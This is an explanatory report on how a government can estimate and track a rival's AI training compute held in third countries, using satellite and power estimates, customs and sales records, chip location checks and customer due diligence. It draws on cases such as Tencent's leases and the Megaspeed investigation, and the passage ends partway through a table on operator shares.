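# Monitoring a rival's AI development when its computing is in a third country

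## What one government needs to know about a rival's computing abroad

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings that provide the power and cooling the chips need. A company can use chips that it doesn't own and that are in another country. Chinese AI developers have rented American-designed chips in Southeast Asia and signed contracts for more in Japan and Australia. American companies plan very large data centres in the Persian Gulf. A government that looks only at a rival's own territory will therefore miss some of the rival's AI training, and it can't tell in advance how much.

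This kind of monitoring involves three states. The monitoring state is the government that watches a rival's AI development. The rival is another state, or a company based there. The host country is the third country, where the chips are located. Often there is also a fourth party, the operator, which runs the data centre or rents out its chips and may come from yet another country. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Chinese internet group Tencent agreed to lease about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle, an American company. In that case the rival was Chinese, the hosts were Southeast Asian, and the operator came from the monitoring state, the United States.

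These labels describe a country's position in a particular case. The United States is the monitoring state when it counts the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, and the rival when China counts American chips in Abu Dhabi.

### Why governments watch computing power

Training builds or changes a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting it in response. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both need compute, which can mean computing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it.

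A developer also needs data and good methods, but those are hard to watch because people can copy them without anybody noticing. Chips are easier to watch because they are physical objects. Few companies can make the best ones, a big cluster of them draws as much electricity as a town, and the data centres around them are costly to conceal, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a government that knows a rival's compute knows something about what the rival can build. Governments also have a direct military interest in compute. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can rent the same kinds of chips that the Pentagon uses in its work on automated targeting.

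An estimate of a rival's compute puts an upper limit on the size of the training run it could have done, but is a much weaker guide to how good the resulting model is. Methods improve, so the same number of chips yields a better model each year, and developers spend a good deal of their compute on experiments that come to nothing.

### The formula for training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, and four quantities determine it:

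**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip can do under ideal conditions. The B200, a Blackwell-generation chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training, and about twice that in a coarser 8-bit format. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40 per cent is a reasonable working figure. Time is in seconds.

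INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, gives a convenient example. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, Tan writes, that the company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Suppose INF Tech put all of them on one training run for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then

2,300 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster like INF Tech's could do that much computation in about four months, and a monitoring state might well care about a model on that scale. Tan therefore seems too reassuring in holding that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust an existing one) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That judgement is roughly right by the standard of the biggest clusters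 of 2026, since the Oracle lease would have given Tencent more than forty times as many chips.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. A government may have counted the chips to within ten per cent, but if it can't tell whether a run lasted one month or six, its estimate is still uncertain by a factor of six, and better satellite pictures won't reduce that uncertainty.

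The example from here on is a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in a country allied to the monitoring state. A Blackwell chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site could hold something like 50,000 of them. If one customer used every chip for a single 90-day training run, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company from the rival state instead rented a fifth of the chips and used them for training half the time over the same period, the rival's training compute would be a tenth of that, about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the building, the chips and very possibly the electricity bill would be the same.

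### Five questions, and what a border does to them

To get from a building to a judgement about the rival, the monitoring state has to answer five questions:

1. How many chips are there, and of what kind?
2. Who uses them?
3. For what?
4. How much training does that come to in total, over all sites?
5. What model results?

A rival's chips are little harder to count when they are in a third country. Satellites can photograph a building site in Malaysia as easily as one in Inner Mongolia. Satellites and signals interception are among what arms-control negotiators call national technical means, the methods a state can use to observe another without anyone's consent. Chips that cross a border also leave shipping and customs records with governments that, unlike Beijing, may be willing to share them.

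Finding out who uses the chips is the hardest part of monitoring a rival's computing abroad. Nearly all the compute inside China serves Chinese customers, so a chip's location there is good evidence of who uses it. In Indonesia or Malaysia, location is almost no help, since one building may hold a local bank's chips next to those of a Chinese AI company. The customer also never has to enter the country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as the use of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware or software. That leaves a contract and a user account, both held by the operator under the host country's law. The monitoring state therefore depends on the operator's customer checks, meaning its duty to establish who its customers are and who owns them. According to Tan,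 customers can get around these checks by using anonymous shell companies to hide the owner and virtual private networks to hide where a user connects from.

It is hard to tell from outside what chips are being used for in any country, but it may be easier in a third country, because an operator in Malaysia might share information with a foreign government, while one in China has no reason to. Cloud companies are technically able to monitor their customers' work, Tan notes, though they generally say they don't. American surveillance law also lets Washington collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan suspects that this is why Chinese companies rent in third countries rather than in the United States, where the law also allowed them to rent until late 2026. The guess is plausible, but Tan cites no Chinese company to support it, and price or the supply of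 chips could also explain the choice. If Tan is right, Chinese companies themselves believe Washington sees less of their work in a third country than it would in the United States.

Training and inference are also harder to separate than the two definitions suggest. Developers run unfinished models to test them and to produce material for further training, so Brookings counts inference for research as part of developing a frontier model. The evidence on how developers divide computing between the two is mixed. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has shifted decisively towards inference, and a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that inference will overtake training from 2027. It also cites a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. A monitoring state that assumed an even split for the 100-megawatt site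 would have no good evidence for or against the assumption.

Borders also make a rival's total compute abroad harder to estimate, because the monitoring state has to add up figures from several countries, each with its own operators and its own willingness to share information. Tan adds that a company can spread one training job over several clusters to make its footprint look smaller. Every site the monitoring state misses lowers its estimate, so these errors don't cancel out as the number of countries grows.

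The border hardly matters once a model is trained, because the model is a file that the company can send home over a network or publish for anyone to download. If the company publishes it, the monitoring state can test it without knowing where it was trained, though it may not be able to tell which chips trained it.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

In the first of the two main arrangements, the rival's companies rent computing power and own nothing in the host country. Tan reports that INF Tech, one of the smaller tenants, was using the chips it rented in Indonesia to train AI systems for financial and scientific work. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their most advanced language models. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought American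 technology through cloud services in third countries. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years ahead.

None of this broke American law when Tan wrote in May 2026. That changed in November, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued a rule, here called the remote access rule. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

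Tencent's arrangement with a Japanese company, Datasection, shows how uncertain the details of even a well-publicised case can be. Tan describes it as a $1.2 billion deal of December 2025 for 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. The provider is Japanese, but the data centres were in Osaka and Sydney, according to a report by the American magazine Barron's, relayed in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection had said only that the customer was one of the world's largest cloud providers; an unnamed person familiar with the matter identified it as Tencent. The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES gives a breakdown that matches the total but not the chip type: 10,000 of the newer B300 chips for Sydney, and a separate purchase of 5,000 B200s. If these are the same 15,000 chips, two thirds of them were for Australia.

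On 16 November 2026, Datasection told investors that an AI infrastructure order worth about 80 billion yen had been cancelled, and cut its sales forecast for the year by 89 per cent. BIS released its rule the same day, but EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026) gives reasons to doubt a connection. Datasection did not name the customer, and attributed the cancellation to project delays and long negotiations over server specifications. At one overseas site, a customer's move from B200 to B300 servers had delayed the start, and the property's owner had already given notice on 31 August. Another overseas facility was already running and stayed in the forecast. An outside observer cannot tell from these documents how many of the 15,000 chips are running, or whether Tencent is using them.

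The Oracle lease was much larger, with a reported value of $7 billion over five years, but it had ended by 4 November. According to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed but could not verify, American officials had raised concerns with Oracle, while officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Both companies had thus heard from their own country's officials before BIS issued the new rule.

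Tencent has supplied the best evidence of what such chips are for. On an earnings call on 18 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, its chief strategy officer said that the company's cloud business mainly runs inference, which a small number of Chinese chips can now handle. Its president, Martin Lau, said that the restrictions would affect training and would probably slow the company's next model. Executives have a motive to play down any harm to revenue, but less reason to invent a delay to their own product, so Lau's remark is some evidence that losing access to foreign chips hurts Tencent's training.

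In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training a model, which the engineers planned to do on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips, as in Datasection's orders, they would have had about 2,400 chips, almost exactly as many as INF Tech's cluster. A state monitoring the cables into Malaysia for unusually large data transfers would have missed this one, because the engineers carried the data in by plane.

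Soon after the November rule, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million contract for B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites the technology publication The Information. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, where 15 per cent is usual, which suggests it badly wanted the capacity. A week later, Nvidia told the companies that build its chips into servers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt concerns new deliveries, so the chips already in those countries are still there to be counted.

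### American campuses in the Gulf

In the second arrangement, the rival's companies build abroad, and China is the obvious state to do the monitoring. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia on data centres for frontier AI. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, fifty times that of the hypothetical site. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, with American companies as operators and customers, and OpenAI announced a 1-gigawatt first stage called Stargate UAE. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the whole campus would have room for about 2.5 million chips, though this figure is based on planned capacity rather than a count of installed chips. In August 2026 Brookings still qualified its discussion of the Gulf agreements with "if realized". Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centre facilities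 in the region that March.

Beijing would face a different problem in Abu Dhabi from the one Washington faces in Indonesia. It would know who the main users are, because the companies have announced themselves, but it would find it harder to learn how they divide the chips between training and inference. Brookings observes that inference benefits from being close to users, because distance adds delay, while training can happen nearly anywhere. The campus is within reach of hundreds of millions of users in the Gulf and South Asia, so it suits inference, but its location does not rule out training. The operator in Malaysia might be persuaded to talk, but the one in Abu Dhabi would be an American company with strong reasons to tell Beijing nothing. That leaves the host government and G42, which might have information to share and some reason to stay on good terms with China.

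### Allies and partners

Only some of these hosts are treaty allies of the United States, though writers on this subject often call them all allies. Japan, Australia and Thailand have defence treaties with Washington, Thailand's going back to the Manila Pact of 1954. The UAE, Singapore and Malaysia are partners, which cooperate with the United States on security or trade but have no such treaty. Indonesia is more distant. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, responded to the November rule by calling the country a friend of the US that has consistently positioned itself as nonaligned, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026).

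A monitoring state can usually ask more of a treaty ally, which tends to have standing arrangements for sharing intelligence and more to lose from a quarrel. A partner or nonaligned country can do business with both sides and has promised neither its help. But a treaty does not reliably predict how Washington treats a host. The November rule requires licences for certain advanced chips bound for Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. Japan, a treaty ally like Thailand, is not on the list.

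## Counting the chips on the host country's territory

A monitoring state can begin its count with satellite photographs, which require nobody's consent. The chips are indoors, so an analyst has to estimate how much electricity the site can use and then work out how many chips that electricity could run.

### From a roof to a power estimate

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. The equipment that removes the heat stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. The transformers at the site's substation give a second estimate. Both figures are closer to upper limits than to measurements, because operators install spare cooling and transformers, and often finish a hall months before the servers arrive.

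Epoch AI has published estimates of this kind for many of the largest AI data centres, using satellite photographs, building permits and company announcements. Most of those sites are American and their owners had announced them, so the work shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre they already know about. It is weaker evidence that they could find a hidden one, or do as well in a country that doesn't publish its permits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to its main methods, but those methods are meant to catch a state that is determined to cheat on a treaty. A government that only wants a rough figure for a commercial site in Malaysia can accept more error.

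Infrared satellites measure how warm the roof and cooling units are, which helps to show whether a finished data centre is running. However, heat from AI chips looks the same as heat from a bank's servers. Infrared images are also less sharp than ordinary photographs, and cloud, which is common over Malaysia and Indonesia, blocks both kinds of image. Weather changes the readings, so a series over several months is much better evidence than a single image.

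The electricity company has the best power figures, because it knows how much capacity an operator has reserved and how much the operator draws. A foreign government can get those figures only with the help of the company or the host state, or by spying. Reserved capacity can be much higher than actual use. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to pay for capacity they reserve and don't use, and gave the example of a site that books 100 megawatts and uses 50, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

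National totals are even less precise. Johari put the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The energy ministry expects the whole country to need less than that in 2027, 22,500 megawatts, of which it assigns 11 per cent to data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. Johari's total is so high because many of the 117 are approved but unfinished. Only 55 were operating in November 2026, and analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) counted 12,300 megawatts of projects with a secured electricity supply. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* gives the country's data centre capacity as 1,400 megawatts, so a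 government that started from the approvals would overestimate it by a factor of about seventeen.

### From megawatts to chips

The H100, the Nvidia chip that came before the Blackwell generation, draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that, to about 1.4 kilowatts. If the hypothetical 100-megawatt site held nothing but H100s, it would have room for

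100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 71,000 chips,

or about 70,000 in round numbers. The earlier figure of 50,000 assumed Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each. Many data centres also run ordinary cloud servers, for websites, email and company databases, and these use up power without adding any AI chips. The table shows what the same 100 megawatts could mean, taking the H100's peak speed as 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format and the B200's as 2.25 × 10¹⁵.

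| What the 100 megawatts run | AI chips | Combined peak speed (10¹⁹ FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s only | 71,000 | 7.1 |
| B200s only | 50,000 | 11.3 |
| 30% ordinary servers, 70% H100s | 50,000 | 5.0 |
| 30% ordinary servers, 70% B200s | 35,000 | 7.9 |
| 70% ordinary servers, 30% B200s | 15,000 | 3.4 |

Two of these sites have 50,000 chips each, but one has more than twice the computing power of the other. A chip count is therefore of limited use to a government that doesn't know the type of chip. A falling count also doesn't necessarily mean falling capability, because an operator that replaced all its H100s with B200s would have fewer chips but about 60 per cent more computing power.

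A site's power consumption is enough to tell whether it could train a leading model, because the computing power in the table varies only by a factor of about three. The technology website Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, has argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power consumption alone, which is right if the aim is an exact number.

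Estimates from electricity bills or photographs are far too imprecise to enforce the American remote access rule. The rule's threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips need about 1 megawatt, or 1 per cent of the hypothetical site's supply. Nobody could detect so small a share from an electricity bill, let alone a photograph.

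### Contracts, customs and sales records

Purchase records usually identify the chip, which removes the largest uncertainty in the table. They come from several sources, and the monitoring state needs different people's help to see the records from each one.

Building contracts are often public and give early warning. Malaysian companies won a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data centre construction work in 2026, The Business Times reports. But that money pays for halls, power and cooling, and the owner may order the chips much later or never. Loans can be more informative, because lenders take equipment as security. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) describes how Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that operates AI chips, pledged its computer equipment to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had provided finance. An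 analyst who found that pledge would learn that the chips existed and that a Chinese company had a financial claim on them.

Customs records cover the chips themselves, since importers declare what the goods are, what they are worth and who sent them. Commercial data firms sell these records for some countries; elsewhere the host government has to share them. The records it holds depend on its own rules. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, The Straits Times reports, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American ones.

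Because Nvidia is an American company, the United States has access to its sales records that no other monitoring state has. Raj reports in *Explained* that American officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to one Singapore customer in May 2025. They didn't need Singapore's permission. China has no comparable way to get the records when it tries to count American chips in Abu Dhabi. Even the United States gets an incomplete picture from them, because Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build them into servers and resell the servers.

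### Megaspeed and the missing chips

The Singapore customer was Megaspeed International, which rents out computing power. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* reports that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, a figure from a Bloomberg review of trade records. These imports made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

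A government can use a sum like that to estimate how many chips to look for and how much power they would need. Suppose that, including its share of the server, an H100 costs about $35,000 and a Blackwell chip about $50,000. On these rough assumptions, $4.6 billion would buy about 130,000 H100s or 92,000 Blackwell chips. Either way the chips would need about 180 megawatts, because each Blackwell chip uses more power. The monitoring state can then add up the data centre capacity that Megaspeed leases. If it found only 100 megawatts, more than two fifths of the hardware would be missing from the known sites.

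A gap like that can have several causes, some of them innocent. Chips often sit in crates until a hall or a power connection is ready. An operator may move servers to another of its sites, or sell them to another company, without breaking any law. It may also have smuggled them to a country that isn't allowed to have them. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these happened, and more than one may have.

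Some chips left the places where the records put them. Johari said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. In late 2026 Bloomberg found servers with Blackwell chips in a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built them, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, which it didn't name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A count based on shipping records would have put those servers in the wrong country. The case proves that smuggling or diversion happens, but gives little indication of how much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of diversion. By 3 December he had acknowledged that some chips had ended up in China, according to headlines on CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag,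 Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

Some people suspect Megaspeed of shipping restricted chips to China, which would make the Southeast Asian total too high. They also suspect it of running chips in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers. In that case the total would be right, and the only question would be who benefits from the chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, which Megaspeed owns, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. YTL Power, which owns the site, called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said that it supplied space, power, cooling and connections.

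None of this has reached a court. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In November 2026 it put the company and six others, including Speedmatrix and the Alibaba subsidiary, on its Entity List, which bars them from buying advanced American technology without a licence. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The government did not find that they had diverted anything. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has charged nobody at Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted chips. American officials also suspect Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, of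 working for Chinese intelligence. She left the company in August 2025.

Part of the difficulty was that no single government had all the records. Washington could see Nvidia's sales, Singapore could investigate the company, and Malaysia had the customs declarations and the buildings. The three governments don't seem to have combined what they had. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in their own investigation the year before, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that neither the United States nor Singapore had made a formal request to his country. Singapore and Malaysia are partners of the United States, and a monitoring state with worse relations could expect less cooperation.

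### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026 Johari said that Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import, though *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), published the same day, described the government as only "considering" such a law. The government also wants to know where each site is and who operates it. Johari later narrowed the requirement to chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry drafting the data centre bill expects it to reach parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

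The declared chip count and the power draw would each be a check on the other. Suppose the hypothetical site were in Johor, declared 20,000 Blackwell chips and drew a steady 100 megawatts. The declared chips would explain 40 of those megawatts. The other 60 might go to ordinary servers, to Chinese-made AI chips that the operator didn't have to declare, or to Nvidia chips that it should have declared and didn't. If the site declared 50,000 chips and drew only 30 megawatts, most of the chips would be idle, still in their boxes, or gone. In either case, officials would know which building to ask about first.

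Tom's Hardware pointed out that the minister hadn't said whether the plan would require operators to declare the models and serial numbers of their chips, or whether officials would visit sites to check. Serial numbers would let a government that found a server in Shanghai look up the Malaysian data centre that had declared it. Without them, the government would have only a total of imports, which stays the same when chips leave the country.

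A foreign government would also depend on Malaysia's willingness to pass the information on. Johari said that if the Americans need confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm", which is a more limited offer than access to the data. Such confirmation is useful to Washington as long as it trusts the Malaysian government's checks.

### How a chip can prove where it is

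Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should put more effort into tracking chips than into hunting for secret data centres. They reason that hidden sites may be hard to find and that improving methods let one training run use several data centres, while the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. The servers in Shanghai support their view, because a photograph of a building in Malaysia doesn't show whether servers have left it.

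One way to track a chip is to have it answer questions from a computer whose location is known. A check in Southeast Asia could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, inside each chip. It keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but can't produce one.
2. A server in Singapore sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its private key to sign the random number and sends the result back.
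4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was random, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

The last step is a short calculation:

**greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two ends. If a query sent from Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, the reply comes from within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, or 25 by a radio link at the full speed of light.

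A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A reply after 50 milliseconds might come from Shanghai, or from Johor over a busy network. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, which relays a Reuters report on Nvidia's version, suggests that the method probably can't locate a chip more precisely than by country. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the method might not tell Johor from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait.

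All of this depends on the private key staying secret. If someone extracts it from a chip, they can copy it to a cheap computer in Johor, which will answer promptly while the chip itself works in Shanghai. Without the key, the computer in Johor would have to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the key the main security issue, and think that chips will probably need better defences against tampering. They assume that the opponent is a well-resourced state. An ordinary smuggler might not be able to extract the key, but a monitoring state has to consider that the rival's government might do it for its companies.

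### Nvidia's software and the American bill

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, presented in December 2025 as an optional service for data centre operators, already does part of this. The operator installs a small program on its servers that sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and network delay. According to CafeF, the chip signs these readings with a certificate it received in the factory, so Nvidia and American inspectors can compare the chip's apparent location with the site on the export licence.

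On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the location-checking software. It said the service covered more than 100,000 chips. Tencent alone had agreed to lease about that many from Oracle. Nvidia also said its staff would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It hadn't said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nor had it explained how the location checks would work in an audit.

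TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on H100s, but that the cryptographic check on a chip's identity works only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If the hypothetical site held 70,000 H100s, its operator could send Nvidia readings from all of them but could not prove that the readings came from genuine chips.

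According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, the software also reports on a machine only if the operator has installed it there and enrolled the machine. A smuggler can leave it out. Nvidia could still compare the chips it has sold with the chips that report, and ask about the rest. The list of chips that don't report would be shorter than the list of all chips sold, but as with Megaspeed's missing megawatts, the explanation could be innocent or guilty, since a chip may also not report because it is in a warehouse, under repair or on a network with no outside connection.

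Operators still have a reason to agree, because they want more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would install the software if that helped its customers get approval, though he worried about another layer of compliance for honest buyers. Nvidia and an operator don't need the host government's consent to make such an arrangement, but the government could forbid it. Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and a host country might develop the same worry about equipment that sends data to an American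 company.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, allows for inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength, and a rule that companies could satisfy with a written statement would add little to the paperwork that failed to keep Gigabyte's servers in Malaysia.

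The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. But the company's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers fits his version better than the association's. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, judged signals from the chips the most efficient option but noted that they reveal smuggling only after it has happened.

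The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act by early November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep the act in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

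## Finding out who rents the chips

Even if every location check works and the monitoring state is certain that 50,000 Blackwell chips are running in Johor, it still doesn't know who is using them, because there are usually several companies between the chips and the user. One owns the building, another owns or runs the chips, and a third may rent them in bulk and sublet them in smaller lots. A landlord such as YTL Power can supply space and electricity for years without learning whose models its tenant's chips are training.

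### How a customer stays out of sight

Suppose a Singapore company asks to rent 10,000 chips at the hypothetical 100-megawatt site. The operator's customer checks start with the company register, which lists directors and shareholders. If the only shareholder is a big Chinese technology group, the check takes an afternoon. If it is a holding company in a place that keeps owners' names private, the operator has to ask the customer who the owners are. It must then either believe the answer or turn the business away, and it will be tempted to believe the answer if its data halls are half empty.

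A broker can make the check nearly useless by renting the chips in its own name and reselling the time. The operator can then investigate the broker thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and never learn which company is training the model. A Chinese company can also pay a foreign firm to train a model and deliver the finished file, so the Chinese company never has an account with the operator. Some customers are hard to classify even when they hide nothing, such as a start-up whose founders have moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore.

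A renter's source of money is harder to disguise than its ownership. The Oracle lease would have cost Tencent $7 billion over five years for about 100,000 chips, or roughly $14,000 per chip per year. At that price, 10,000 chips cost $140 million a year. A shell company with no sales can't pay that by itself, so a careful operator will want a large deposit or a guarantor, and the guarantor may well be the party the monitoring state is looking for. A customer who wants 300 chips pays about $4 million a year, which an ordinary start-up could raise. Customer checks should therefore work better on big renters, who matter most, provided that the operator wants to know who its customers are.

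The operator has no general duty to tell a foreign government what it learns. A government can compel disclosure if the operator is one of its own companies or needs something that only that government can license. The United States has both powers over a good part of the world's computing, and few other states have much of either.

### Operators under American jurisdiction

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad, so several states can have authority over the same building. Australia has authority over Datasection's Sydney site because of its location, and Japan does because a Japanese company runs it. If Washington had wanted the name of Datasection's customer, it could have asked either ally or used its control over the chips.

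Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how much of the computing outside the United States is run by American companies. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no information from the tool's summaries, and a person reviewed every entry. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

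| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

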